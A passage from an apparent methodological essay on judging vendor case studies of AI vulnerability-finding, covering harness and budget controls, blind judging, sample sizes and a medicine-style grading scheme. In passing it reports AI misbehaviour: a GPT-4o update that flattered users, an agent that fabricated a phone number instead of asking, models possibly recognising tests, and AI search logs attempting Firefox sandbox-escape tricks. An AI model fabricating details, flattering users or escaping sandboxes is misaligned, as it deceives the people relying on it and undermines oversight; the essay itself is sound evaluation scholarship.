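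The company should also freeze each harness and record its contents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found large differences between harnesses. One gives the model no tools to call, while another gives it 35. Some keep the full history of a session and others condense it. They also differ in whether the model, the harness or the user decides what to do next. A small change to any of these features could look like an improvement in the model.

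The next step is to run both models in both harnesses, for four combinations. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports scores that suggest why all four are useful. In one harness, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score on a programming test from 49.0% to 73.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, the score ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. A developer who switched both model and harness at once could gain 20 points or more from either change.

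The survey also reports that the choice of harness mattered less for newer models, which scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But that range combines Opus 4 in one harness with Opus 4.5 in others, so some of the difference may come from the model.

Bulut found that incomplete crossing, where not every model is run in every harness, can badly distort estimates of how much each contributes. Across all 166 runs, the harness appeared to account for 38% of the variation in agents' ability and the model for 53%. Among the 35 runs in which models and harnesses overlapped, the harness's share was 14% and the model's was 81%. With so few runs, these estimates are rough, and the harness's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. In the full data, the split depended mostly on the assumptions of the statistical method, because when a model appears in only one harness, its effect can't be separated from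 the harness's.

The company should assign files to combinations at random to avoid giving one combination the files with the most bugs. It should also interleave the runs of different combinations, in case the service slows down or changes halfway through. If engineers adjust the prompts beforehand, they should use files outside the test and spend equal time with each model. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures which model the engineers know better.

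### Matching the budget

Matching budgets keeps the results of a larger search from being mistaken for those of a better model. But the company has to decide what to match, and that decision can change which model does better.

| What is equal | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Which model finds more per attempt? | One model may work longer or cost more on each run |
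| Tokens per run | Which model does more with the same amount of text? | A token from one model may cost several times as much |
| Dollars | Which model finds more for the money? | The result can change when a developer changes its prices |

For example, the new model might cost $20 per run and find a bug in 12% of files, while the old one costs $4 and finds a bug in 4%. With one run per file, the new model finds three times as many. With equal money, the old model gets five runs per file. If each run has an independent 4% chance of success, the old model will find a bug in

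1 − 0.96^5 ≈ 18%

of files, and it wins. If it finds bugs in the same 4% of files every time, the extra runs add nothing and it loses. The company can't work out which of these is closer to the truth from single runs, so it has to make the extra ones.

The simplest approach is to limit one quantity and record the other two. *Mingbird* (2026), a test of software that lets small open models do practical tasks, gave every version of the software the same budget. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting the success rate per dollar, or the chance of at least one success in many attempts, so that readers can see how a larger budget would change the results.

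### Human hours and repeated runs

Human work counts toward the budget too. If experts steer the new model but not the old one, the measured difference between the models includes the effect of the experts' work. The company can forbid help during a run, except to restart the run after a technical failure, and log the time and reason for each exception. It should also log the hours spent on setup and on checking reports. In the test that put an app in Apple's store, Kapoor and colleagues needed about eight hours of human work and $50 of computing before the main run, including two rehearsals that exposed faults in the harness.

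Checking time needs a limit as well. A team that can check only 50 reports should draw the same number at random from each combination. If it checked the new model's reports first and ran out of time, the old model would seem to have found fewer bugs.

Repeating some runs shows how much of a difference could be luck. Three runs on each of 59 files cost the same as one run on each of 177 files, but they provide less information about the average success rate. If results on the same file have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective sample size gives

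177 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) ≈ 89

The company should spend most of its budget running the model on different files, and repeat the runs on a random sample of them. The repeats show whether the model would find a given bug again, which single runs on other files can't show.

### Judges who don't know which model wrote the report

A judge who expects the new model to be better may count its doubtful reports as correct. *Preliminary Guidelines for Empirical Research in Software Engineering* (Kitchenham, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2001) recommends blind marking as the remedy. Software engineers always know which tool they are using, so a study can't be blind throughout, but the person marking a list of defects doesn't need to know which tool produced it.

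Removing an AI model's name from its reports may not hide their source, because models have recognisable writing styles. The company can have each report rewritten in a standard form that gives the bug's location, the steps to trigger it and the likely damage. It can then shuffle the reports and give them to judges who had no other part in the study. The 2026 trial guidelines also advise measuring how well the judges agree, with a minimum such as 0.70 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

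Known negatives test both the models and the judges. Repaired files, like the repaired FreeBSD function that exposed false alarms in Fort's test, show how often a model reports a bug that isn't there. False reports mixed in with the real ones show how often a judge accepts them. Adding some reports of known bugs shows how often the judge recognises a real one. If judges accept a share s of the known real reports and a share f of the false ones, then

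true share = (accepted share − f) / (s − f)

If judges accept 60% of a model's reports, 95% of reports known to be real and 30% of reports known to be false, then about (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 46%, of the model's reports are real. The known false reports should come from both models, since a newer model may write more convincing ones.

Some results need little human judgment. If a test reliably crashes the program, there is a bug, though someone still has to decide how serious it is and whether two reports describe the same bug.

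### One outcome, and every run

A search produces many numbers, such as total bugs, serious bugs, working exploits and bugs per dollar. If a company tests five independent outcomes at the 5% level and the new model is no better on any of them, the company still has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. It should therefore choose one main outcome before the runs begin and publish the choice with a date. In this example, the main outcome is the share of files in which a run finds at least one confirmed security bug. If the company has to change the main outcome later, the guidelines advise reporting both the original and the revised analysis.

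Publishing predictions in advance also lets readers see which ones failed. Starace correctly predicted that the harness would change a model's score by at least 10 points (the largest gap was 28), but wrongly predicted that one harness would do better on file-reading tasks.

The company should report every run it started, including those that crashed, ran out of money or ended because the model refused the task. If it drops failed runs, the model that fails more often will look better than it is. The company should count refusals separately, because they may reflect a developer's safeguards rather than a lack of ability. They are still failures for a customer who has to work with the same safeguards.

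Publishing the result of each run also helps others find mistakes. Bulut checked the summaries of 41 runs against the task-by-task results and found two that did not match. One run had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unsolved. Readers could find this mismatch only by comparing the headline score with the file.

Finally, a vendor that tests its own model has an interest in the result. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend independent assessors, but call this a partial solution because the assessors may also be biased. A vendor could at least let outsiders judge the reports and analyse the data with the models' names hidden.

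### How many runs the comparison needs

Suppose the old model finds a confirmed bug in 4% of files in the new harness, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 12%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each combination searches different files, the number of files it needs is

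n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.12,

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.1056) / 0.0064 = 176.4

The company therefore needs 177 files per combination, or 708 runs for all four. At $20 a run, about what Anthropic paid in its OpenBSD search, the runs would cost roughly $14,000.

Smaller differences cost much more to detect. A rise from 4% to 8%, for example, would take 549 files per combination. The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI, because false positives could set a bad precedent in a young field. This stricter threshold also raises the cost. Detecting the rise from 4% to 12% would then take 300 files per combination and about $24,000 in all.

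Even a successful test may leave the size of the gain very uncertain. If the old model finds bugs in 7 of 177 files and the new one in 21 of another 177, the new model's rate is three times as high, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.3 to 6.9. The test would show that the new model is better, but someone deciding whether it is worth five times the price would need to test more files.

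### Searching the same files with every combination

The company can save money by having every combination search the same files. A file full of bugs then helps both models equally, so the difference between them depends less on which files were chosen.

When both models are tested on the same files, only the files where one succeeds and the other fails provide evidence about which is better. If both models succeeded on five of the same files in the example with 7 and 21 successes, the old model succeeded alone on two files and the new one alone on 16. If the models were equally good, each of those 18 files would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 760 tries, for a P-value of 0.001. Treating the two sets of results as if they came from different files would give a P-value of about 0.006, which just misses the guidelines' stricter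 threshold.

The number of files needed depends on how often the models disagree. If D is the share of files on which only one succeeds and d is the difference between their success rates, then

n = (1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²))² / d²

If the new model finds a bug in every file where the old one does, D is 8% and the company needs 96 files. If it finds a bug in only three quarters of those files, D is 10% and the company needs 121. If success with one model is unrelated to success with the other, the company needs about 180 files and saves none.

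With all four combinations, the analysis has to account for the difficulty of each file. Bulut used a model of this form:

log-odds of success = model's ability + harness's ability + pair effect − difficulty of the task

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The pair effect covers whatever the model and the harness do not explain separately, such as the effect of a harness that suits one model unusually well. It also includes luck when each pair has only one run, which is another reason to repeat some runs.

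### Reading the four results

The four success rates might look like this:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 4% |
| New model | 6% | 12% |

Replacing the model adds 4 percentage points in the old harness and 8 in the new one. The average, 6 points, is the model's main effect. Replacing the harness adds 2 points with the old model and 6 with the new one, so its main effect is 4 points. The interaction is the difference between the model's two effects, 8 − 4 = 4 points. When the interaction is large, the main effect can mislead. Here, replacing the model would gain the company 4 or 8 points, depending on the harness, rather than the average of 6.

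The effects do not interact when measured as ratios. The new model triples the success rate in both harnesses, and the new harness doubles it with both models, which together account exactly for the sixfold rise from 2% to 12%. Both measures are valid. The company needs percentage points to predict how many extra bugs it will have to fix, while the ratio may be a better guide to other code with fewer bugs. It should choose one for the main analysis before it sees the results.

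The interaction is much harder to measure than the main effects. A main effect is the average of two differences, while the interaction is one difference minus the other, which has twice the standard error. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. With 177 different files per combination, the 4-point interaction in the table would have a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 11. Detecting it with 80% power would take 1,080 files per combination and cost about $86,000.

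Most companies could reasonably leave the interaction between model and harness uncertain. In the part of Bulut's data where models and harnesses overlapped, the interaction was real but accounted for only 5% of the variation in ability. In 13 of 15 comparisons of two models run in the same two harnesses, the same model did better in both. But a few pairs can still be bad matches even if the interaction is small on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a harness where GPT-4o scored only 26%. GPT-4o scored 38% to 39% in two other harnesses.

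The data also cover submissions from October 2023 to September 2026, when models improved enormously. The model's 81% share is therefore weak evidence about comparisons between two successive models, where the harness could easily matter more.

### The cheapest useful version

A company that has already adopted the new harness may only want to know what the new model adds. It can then drop both combinations that use the old harness, and needs only to rerun the old model in the new harness on the same code. With separate files, this takes 354 runs and costs about $7,000. For Firefox, the rerun would supply the missing figure for Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's pipeline.

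A vendor that has kept the exact code, the harness and the results of every run with the new model only has to pay for the old model's runs, which would cost about $3,500 for 177 files. The judges should still look at both models' reports together, because a panel that meets months later may apply a different standard.

The company can skip repeated runs if it cares only about the average, and it can skip blind judges if an automatic test decides what counts. Budgets, code and counting rules still have to be the same for both models. If any of them changes along with the model, the result is another before-and-after comparison with the same confounders as the original case study.

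This more limited comparison can't show how much the harness contributed or whether the new model would help a team with a simpler harness. It may also be unfair to the old model if engineers designed the harness around the new one. That unfairness would weaken a general claim that the new model is better, but it doesn't matter to a company choosing a model for that harness, because the company would face the same disadvantage if it kept the old model.

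### When the old model is no longer available

If the developer has retired the old model, the company can sometimes test the new model under the old conditions. For Firefox, it would run Mythos Preview in Anthropic's February harness, with the same budget, on the code as it was before the first fixes. Comparing the result with the original 22 vulnerabilities would measure the model's effect in the old harness. The original search would be a historical control, but a much closer match than the months of 2025. The main danger is that a later model may have learned about the published fixes in training.

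Estimating the old model's result from other tests is less promising. Bulut tried to predict how a model would do in a harness it had never used, based on its results in other harnesses and the harness's results with other models. The predictions missed by an average of 7.4 percentage points, about the same as the 7.2-point error from averaging the model's other scores. Both errors are nearly as large as the 8-point gain the company in the example is trying to detect.

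The old model's developer could prevent the problem by saving a set of results and the frozen code and harness before retiring the model. Later models could then be run on the same test, although the bugs in it would have been published before those models came out.

### When people learn from the first attempt

An agent starts each run without memories of the last one unless the harness keeps them, but people remember their earlier attempts. Kitchenham and colleagues warn that a second attempt at finding bugs may be easier than the first, whatever method the person uses. If engineers search a program with the old model and then with the new one, they will already know where to look the second time.

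The company can give engineers different tasks and randomly assign a model to each, as METR did with access to AI. It should analyse every task in its assigned group, even if the engineer secretly used the other model, because moving the task would let engineers' choices affect the comparison. It should also record which model engineers actually used.

When a whole team has to use the same model, the company has to randomise teams instead of individuals, which gives it less evidence from the same number of people. In an example from Kitchenham and colleagues, a university wants to compare two testing methods using four tutorial groups of ten students. Assigning the 40 students individually leaves 38 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating random variation, while assigning whole groups leaves only two. A company that randomises four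 teams likewise has a very small experiment, however many people are in them.

A staggered introduction can help when everyone will eventually get the new model. With six projects, two could switch in March, two in April and two in May, in random order. In March, the four projects still waiting show what would have happened without the switch. If their counts rise too, something other than the new model is raising them, such as a company-wide push to fix bugs.

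A single project can use the old model in some weeks and the new one in others, in random order. As in an n-of-1 trial, earlier weeks can affect later ones. Bugs found in one week are gone the next, and engineers may keep good habits they learned with the new model when they return to the old one. Giving each week a new random set of files solves the first problem but not the second.

### Using the trend when there is no control group

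If the company switches everything on one day and can't switch back, it can still compare later results with the earlier trend. This is called an interrupted time series, in which researchers measure the same group many times before and after a change. Hein and Lamé (2020), in *Evaluating Engineering Design Methods*, place it below designs with a concurrent control group in medicine's ranking of study designs.

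A team might confirm 10, 12, 14 and 16 bugs in the four weeks before a new model arrives, and 24, 26, 28 and 30 in the four weeks after. The weekly average rises from 13 to 27, a gain of 14. But the count was already rising by two a week. If that had continued, the team would have confirmed 18, 20, 22 and 24 bugs, so the gain above the trend is only six a week.

Two measurements always lie on a straight line, so a team needs at least three from before the model change to see any scatter around the trend. Real counts vary a lot, so a dozen weeks of data on each side of the change would be safer. Even a long series can't separate the effects of two changes made on the same day, such as a new model and a new harness.

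Randomisation has the same limit. As Hein and Lamé point out, a study that tests a package of changes as a whole shows only their combined effect, and one part may be responsible for all of it. A company could randomly assign a new model and harness to half its projects and get an excellent estimate of the upgrade's effect without learning how much of it came from the model. That estimate may be all a buyer needs, but it would not support a vendor's claim about its model.

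### When to stop adjusting and start comparing

All these designs need a harness that stays the same throughout the test, but engineers working with a new model tend to improve it every week. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* describes a similar difficulty in surgery, where results depend on the skill and experience of the whole team, and surgeons keep changing a new technique in response to early cases. A trial that starts too soon may test a version that nobody will use again.

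Surgical researchers first published the IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study) in 2009. It divides the development of a technique into these five stages, with a different kind of study for each. The right-hand column below adapts the framework to AI.

| Stage | In surgery | For a new AI search method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | First use, on a few chosen patients | First verified success |
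| 2a. Development | Surgeons record changes until the technique is stable | Engineers log every change to the harness |
| 2b. Exploration | Several hospitals learn the technique and settle who should have it | Several teams try a fixed version and settle the targets and the outcome |
| 3. Assessment | Usually a randomised trial against standard treatment | Both models in both harnesses |
| 4. Long-term study | Registries of patients | Records of patches, false alarms and costs |

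Dutch surgeons kept a stage 2a record while developing a new operation for cancer of the gullet. *Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* describes a form covering four phases of each operation, where the surgeons recorded how satisfied they were with each step, what they had changed and what they wanted to improve next time. They wanted a technique stable enough for others to copy. A similar log for a harness would let readers tell which version produced which bugs.

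IDEAL also recommends an open register of all new surgical procedures, whether or not they succeeded, and a registered plan before patients join a stage 2a study, according to *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*. A similar register for AI would supply the total number of attempts, which most case series lack. However, *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* notes that the framework is not widely used and that people sometimes apply it wrongly, partly because they have to decide for themselves which stage a procedure has reached.

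A technique can have a large number of cases and still be at an early stage. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026), which adapts IDEAL to medical AI, points out that developers may train an algorithm on millions of past records and still have no evidence from live use. Firefox's second round turned up 271 bugs, but Mozilla's engineers were still improving their pipeline, so it belongs at stage 2a.

AI developers release new models every few months, so a vendor that waits for its harness to be finished may never run the comparison. It can instead copy the harness on a chosen date and use only that copy for the comparison, while its engineers keep improving the original.

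## A grading scheme for vendor case studies, and the objections to it

Few vendors have run a comparison like this, so readers usually judge claims on weaker evidence. The scheme below grades each claim instead of each document. It combines GRADE's four levels of confidence with the Oxford levels' separate ranking for each question, and it lowers the grade for faults common in AI case studies. Nobody has tested whether different readers would give the same grades.

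Giving a whole document a single grade would lose information, because a flaw that undermines one claim may not affect another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise accepts that a trial that fails on internal validity can still describe what happened, even though it can't show what caused it.

Each cell gives the least evidence that earns the grade.

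| Claim | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Someone independent of the developer confirmed the result, and the account describes the human help | Someone independent confirmed the result, but the amount of human help is unclear | Only the developer confirmed the result, but it gave a detailed account | An announcement without details |
| Frequency | A full count of attempts on a fair sample of targets | A full count of attempts or targets, on a sample that may not be typical | A rough or partial count | Successes only |
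| Size of gain | The same judges and counting rule for both results, with enough data to pin down the difference | The same judges and rule, but few data or one measurement on each side | Different rules, with enough detail to convert one count into the other | No baseline, or counts that nobody can reconcile |
| Attribution | A controlled comparison with enough runs to make luck unlikely | A controlled comparison with few runs or small remaining differences | A before-and-after comparison in which the other changes were probably small | No comparison, or one in which other changes could explain most of the difference |
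| Transfer | Several outside teams got similar results in settings like the reader's | One outside team did | Results from several settings, but with important differences from the reader's | One unusual setting |

High confidence means further evidence is very unlikely to overturn the claim. Very low confidence means the evidence hardly bears on the claim, which may still be true.

### Moving a grade down or up

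After finding the right cell, a reader lowers the grade by one level for each serious fault that the cell doesn't already take into account. Five faults are especially common:

- No denominator. This is fatal to a frequency claim and harmless to an existence claim. It also weakens attribution, because more successes may come from more attempts.
- Co-interventions, such as a new harness that arrived with the new model. They weaken attribution but not the size of the gain, since the count rose whatever the cause.
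- The vendor as sole judge. This can affect any claim, but matters less when an automatic test decides what counts.
- Changed counting rules. Curl's maintainers classed 80% of the November scanner's reports as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports they had received earlier in the year. Stenberg attributes some of that to the scanner's eagerness to call bugs vulnerabilities, but the maintainers had also become stricter.
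- Possible leakage into training data. This weakens a claim that a system worked something out for itself. It can also weaken attribution, because a newer model may have read answers that were not yet public when developers trained the old one.

Someone still has to judge results that pass an automatic test. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that had been found with Opus 4.6 and checked by a crash detector. Carlini and colleagues report that all of them were real, but Mozilla counted only 22 as vulnerabilities.

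Three things can raise a grade. One is independent verification, which at least cancels the penalty for a vendor judging its own work. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* noted that nobody had independently replicated Anthropic's test of Firefox exploits, where the new model succeeded about 90 times as often as the old one. ExploitBench, which outside researchers built, later supported the claim that the new model is better at writing exploits, but not the figure of 90.

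The second is a very large effect on a stable baseline. A ratio above 10 is a reasonable minimum, provided the other changes could not have produced it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a smaller effect. High-severity and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May (increases of 142% and 262%). Epoch AI thought this looked "a lot like a smoking gun". It is good evidence that something changed, and the timing fits Mythos Preview, but a surge of searching with other models could also have tripled the count.

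Finally, a grade can rise if all the important known biases run against the claim. In METR's second trial of AI coding tools, for example, developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably understated how much time AI saves. Mythos Preview's Firefox result doesn't qualify, because engineers had already removed many bugs from the version it searched, but it also had a better harness and perhaps far more runs. GRADE's 2025 rules no longer allow grades to rise for this reason.

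### Five grades for one case study

Firefox's 271 bugs earn grades from high to very low, depending on what a reader wants to conclude.

The existence claim, that Mythos Preview found serious flaws nobody knew about, gets a high grade. Mozilla's engineers, who don't work for Anthropic, confirmed and fixed the bugs, and they described how the harness worked and what they did themselves. They also made 12 bug reports public, though Mozilla admits the selection was somewhat arbitrary.

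Even here, the 180 high-severity bugs support only a claim about serious flaws, not one about working attacks. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when it shows certain dangerous symptoms, such as the misuse of freed memory, and generally doesn't check whether anyone could turn it into an attack. One such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the attacker still has to get through the browser's other defences.

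The frequency claim gets a very low grade because Mozilla didn't publish the number of runs. Without that number, a team can't use the case study to estimate how many bugs to expect from 1,000 runs.

The size of the gain, from 22 bugs to 271, gets a moderate grade. Mozilla judged the bugs in both campaigns, and counting bugs instead of CVEs makes the two figures comparable. But each figure comes from a single campaign, and another with the same tools might have found many more or many fewer.

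The claim that the new model caused the twelvefold rise gets a very low grade for attribution. The more modest claim that the new model helped gets a low grade. Mozilla's engineers saw improvements when they swapped models in the same pipeline, but they published no counts. That second grade is for the Firefox account alone. The new model also did better than its predecessor at related work in Anthropic's tests with a fixed number of runs and in the outside benchmarks, so a reader who considers all the evidence can be much more confident that it helped.

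The claim that Mozilla's results would transfer to other software gets a low grade. Epoch AI's count suggests that many organisations were finding more vulnerabilities at about the same time, but it doesn't show who found them or how. Most companies also lack Mozilla's experience with fuzzing and don't have 100 people to write and review patches.

### Six cases compared

The next table applies the scheme to six cases. For each, it grades one prominent claim that people have made or might easily take from the case.

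| Case | Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's 271 bugs | The new model caused the twelvefold rise | Very low | The harness, effort and targets also changed and could explain most of it |
| The test on 7,000 entry points | The new model caused the increase in severe crashes | Moderate | Each model had the same number of runs, but Anthropic built, ran and graded the test |
| The May curl scan | The new model is no better than earlier AI tools | Very low | One scan came after months of searches that had removed the easier bugs |
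| AISLE's replication | The system matters more than the model | Very low | The small models were given the right function, and no model had to do a full search |
| The C compiler | Agents can write a compiler that handles the C files of the Linux kernel | High | Outsiders tested the compiler, and Carlini described the human help |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | The model gets results on about 9% of the problems it receives | Moderate | OpenAI gave the number of problems, but they may not be typical |

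Two of the three very low grades went to claims by people who doubted Anthropic. A sceptic who says a model adds nothing is making a causal claim, and needs a comparison as much as the vendor does.

Narrower claims from the same cases get higher grades. The claim that small models can spot the FreeBSD flaw in an isolated function gets a moderate grade, because AISLE didn't make the models it tested and Fort published the prompts and answers for anyone to check. The grade isn't high because only AISLE, which has its own system to sell, judged the results. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models received snippets of code with hints, but that objection applies only to the broad claim.

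The curl maintainers confirmed that the scan found a real vulnerability, but it is less certain how far the model found it alone. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reproduces the scan's notes, which describe the review as a "hand-driven analysis" in which AI agents read files in parallel. The person who ran the scan is anonymous, and the notes don't make clear how much that person steered it. The claim that the model found the flaw unaided therefore gets only a moderate grade.

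The compiler gets a high grade for what it does but a very low one as evidence that agents can design a new kind of compiler, because the model's training data probably included the code of existing compilers.

### How M-CARE grades case reports

*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) also borrows from medicine. It sets a standard 13-section format for reports of abnormal behaviour in AI models, much like a doctor's case report, and grades each report by the strength of its evidence.

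| Level | Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's own account, an unverified report or an uncontrolled observation | 8 |
| 2 | Structured observation with some controls | 11 |
| 3 | A controlled experiment that changes one factor, repeated by the same group | 1 |
| 4 | The same, repeated by a different group | 0 |

These levels resemble the attribution row of the scheme above, except that M-CARE reserves the highest level for results that a second group has reproduced. That requirement is sensible where the experimenters also designed the test, and it would keep nearly every vendor case study from reaching level 4.

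The main difference is that M-CARE assigns one level to the whole case. One of its level 2 cases is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter its users excessively. Millions of people noticed the behaviour and OpenAI acknowledged it, so the existence claim deserves a high grade. Jeong's explanation, that successive rounds of training on human feedback made the flattery worse, is much less certain, and a single level can't show that difference.

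The only level 3 case shows the same problem with transfer. When Jeong told a model to compete in a game about trust, its cooperation rate fell from 95% to 20%. That is strong evidence that the instructions changed its behaviour in that game. But across five games, Jeong's index of how far instructions override a model's usual behaviour ranged from 0.75 to 0.10. Someone who assumed the first result would carry over to the other games would often have been badly wrong.

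The number of cases can also mislead. All eight level 1 cases come from one agent, Hazel_OC, which reported on its own behaviour. In one, it said it had received 76 ambiguous instructions in a month and asked about none of them. Eight reports from one agent can suggest what to look for in others, but provide almost no evidence of how common the behaviour is.

### What randomisation does and doesn't secure

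Controlled comparisons rank highest in the attribution row, and the best of these assign targets at random. Some philosophers of science think medical researchers expect too much of randomisation.

John Worrall, in *Why There's No Cause to Randomize* (2007), argued that randomisation can't guarantee balanced groups. Patients differ in countless ways, so chance will almost certainly leave the groups unequal in some of them. If there were 20 independent factors, each with a 5% chance of a serious imbalance, the chance of at least one would be

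1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Worrall accepts that randomisation stops doctors from choosing who gets the treatment, but thinks they could prevent that in other ways.

The calculation is right, but an imbalance in one factor need not distort the result much. The distortion depends on the combined effect of all the imbalances, some of which will cancel out. Randomisation lets researchers calculate how large that combined effect is likely to be, and the confidence interval allows for it. A trial with a narrow interval can still mislead by chance, but only at a known rate.

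Worrall's objection is weaker still for AI models. Engineers can give both models the same files, so the files can't be unbalanced. Random assignment remains useful for the order of the runs, and for any test in which people use the models and would remember their first attempt.

Nancy Cartwright makes a different objection in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007). An ideal randomised trial can prove that a treatment worked for the people in the trial. To conclude that it will work for other people, a doctor also has to know, from outside the trial, which other factors its effect depended on and whether they are present in the new patients.

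This is correct, and it is why attribution and transfer have separate rows. Firefox provides an example of such a factor. Human researchers had sometimes escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript builds its objects. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes in the most privileged part of the browser. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they found many failed attempts to use the same trick. In a browser without that defence, the same models might have found several more ways out. Even a perfectly randomised comparison on Firefox would not have revealed this, but someone who had read the logs could take it into account.

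### Whether any ranking can work

Jacob Stegenga's *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014) rejects rankings of study designs altogether. The quality of a study's evidence depends not only on its design but also on its size, the care of the people who ran it and the choice of outcome, among many other things, and the importance of these factors varies from case to case. Any fixed order will therefore sometimes rank worse evidence above better evidence.

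GRADE already partly meets this objection, because reviewers can move a rating up or down. But Stegenga points out elsewhere that different tools for assessing the quality of medical studies often give the same study different ratings, and that people using the same tool disagree with one another. Reviewers still need the judgement that a fixed ranking was supposed to replace, because they have to decide how many points to take off.

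The scheme for vendor case studies is open to the same criticism. The test on 7,000 entry points gets a moderate grade because Anthropic graded its own results, but nothing in the scheme proves that a self-interested judge should lower the grade by exactly one level. A reader who thinks that a crash needs no interpretation could reasonably leave the grade at high.

The best defence is to publish the reason with every grade, as the table of six cases does. Two readers who disagree about the 7,000 entry points can see that they agree about the number of runs and disagree only about the judge. An outside team could settle that disagreement by regrading a sample of the crashes. Two people could also grade each claim independently and report where they differed. With only four levels, careful readers are bound to differ by one level sometimes, but if they often differed by two or three, the scheme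 would not be worth using.

A reader could also drop the grades and keep only the reasons. That would satisfy Stegenga, but without grades it would be harder to compare cases or notice when someone applies a stricter standard to results they dislike.

### Discovery and evaluation

Jan Vandenbroucke, an epidemiologist, argued in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* (2008) that medicine needs two opposite rankings of evidence. Randomised trials rank highest and case reports lowest for evaluating a treatment, but the order reverses for discovering something new. A trial can only test an existing idea, and new ideas often come from surprising cases.

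The scheme is consistent with Vandenbroucke in that a single well-documented case can earn a high grade for an existence claim. But a discovery can be valuable long before it earns a high grade. If readers ignored everything graded low or very low, most new capabilities would go unnoticed until someone ran a trial, and nobody would have a reason to run one.

A weak result can still be a good reason to look further, and curl is an example. The May scan was poor evidence about how good Mythos Preview was, and it found only one minor vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort followed, and that a later update fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever in one curl release. One had been in the code since March 2001. The scan may not have caused all of that effort, because researchers were already sending the project many AI-assisted reports.

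The grades therefore shouldn't determine what people investigate. A striking but unsupported claim may deserve a test more than a well-supported one that nobody doubts, because the test could change more minds.

### Evidence from run logs

Another objection is that the scheme pays too much attention to comparisons and too little to mechanisms. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that doctors can normally establish a cause only if they have both evidence that the treatment makes a difference and some account of how it could do so.

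Doctors often have to guess how a treatment works, and a plausible guess can be disastrous. Some heart drugs were expected to help because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but they increased sudden deaths. An AI agent leaves a much fuller record of how it reached a result. Its log can show that it read a file, identified a possible flaw, and wrote a test that crashed the program. If nobody intervened along the way, the log is strong evidence that the system found the flaw.

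Logs can also show things that a count of successes would miss. The agent that published an app for Kapoor and colleagues was spending $35 an hour, mostly on checking whether Apple had replied. Without being asked, it handed the checks to smaller agents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the cost to $3 an hour. The published app was the same, but the log is evidence that the agent could also reduce its own costs, which nobody had set out to test.

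However, a log from the new model can't show what the old model would have done. The old model might have taken the same steps, or found the same flaw by a different route. Supporting an attribution claim requires logs from both models. If the old model read the right file 20 times and never suspected anything, while the new one recognised the flaw at once, the logs would explain the difference in their scores and make luck a less likely cause.

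Logs can also be hard to analyse. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, and that no method of analysis is sure to find everything important in them. The model's explanations of its own behaviour are weaker evidence than its actions. M-CARE gives these explanations their own section in each report, but leaves open whether they reflect real self-knowledge or a story the model made up afterwards.

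For these reasons, good logs can raise the grade of an existence claim from moderate to high by showing how much help the system had. They can also strengthen an attribution claim that a comparison already supports, but they can't replace the comparison.

### Where the analogy with medicine breaks down

A doctor can never know what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment, and much of medical research is a way around that problem. The problem nearly disappears with AI models because engineers can run the old and new models on identical copies of a task.

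Graders have reason to be stricter with vendors than with doctors, because vendors can more easily run a controlled comparison. A surgeon may have only ten patients with a rare disease and may be unable to withhold treatment from five of them. A vendor that publishes a before-and-after comparison could usually have rerun the old model for a few thousand dollars. If it chose not to, or left out the result, readers have no reason to be lenient.

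Identical tasks are not always possible. An agent with internet access will find more online next year than this year, so Kapoor and colleagues warn that repeating an evaluation later may not give comparable results. Companies also update models during a study, so under the 2026 trial guidelines, researchers should keep the version fixed.

Unlike a tumour, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, reasoning that if it succeeds, it has the ability whether or not it knew about the test. That reasoning works for claims that an ability exists, but less well for claims about how a model normally behaves. They had also told the agent that they would judge it by how much avoidable help it needed, and they suspect this may have encouraged it to invent a phone number instead of asking for one.

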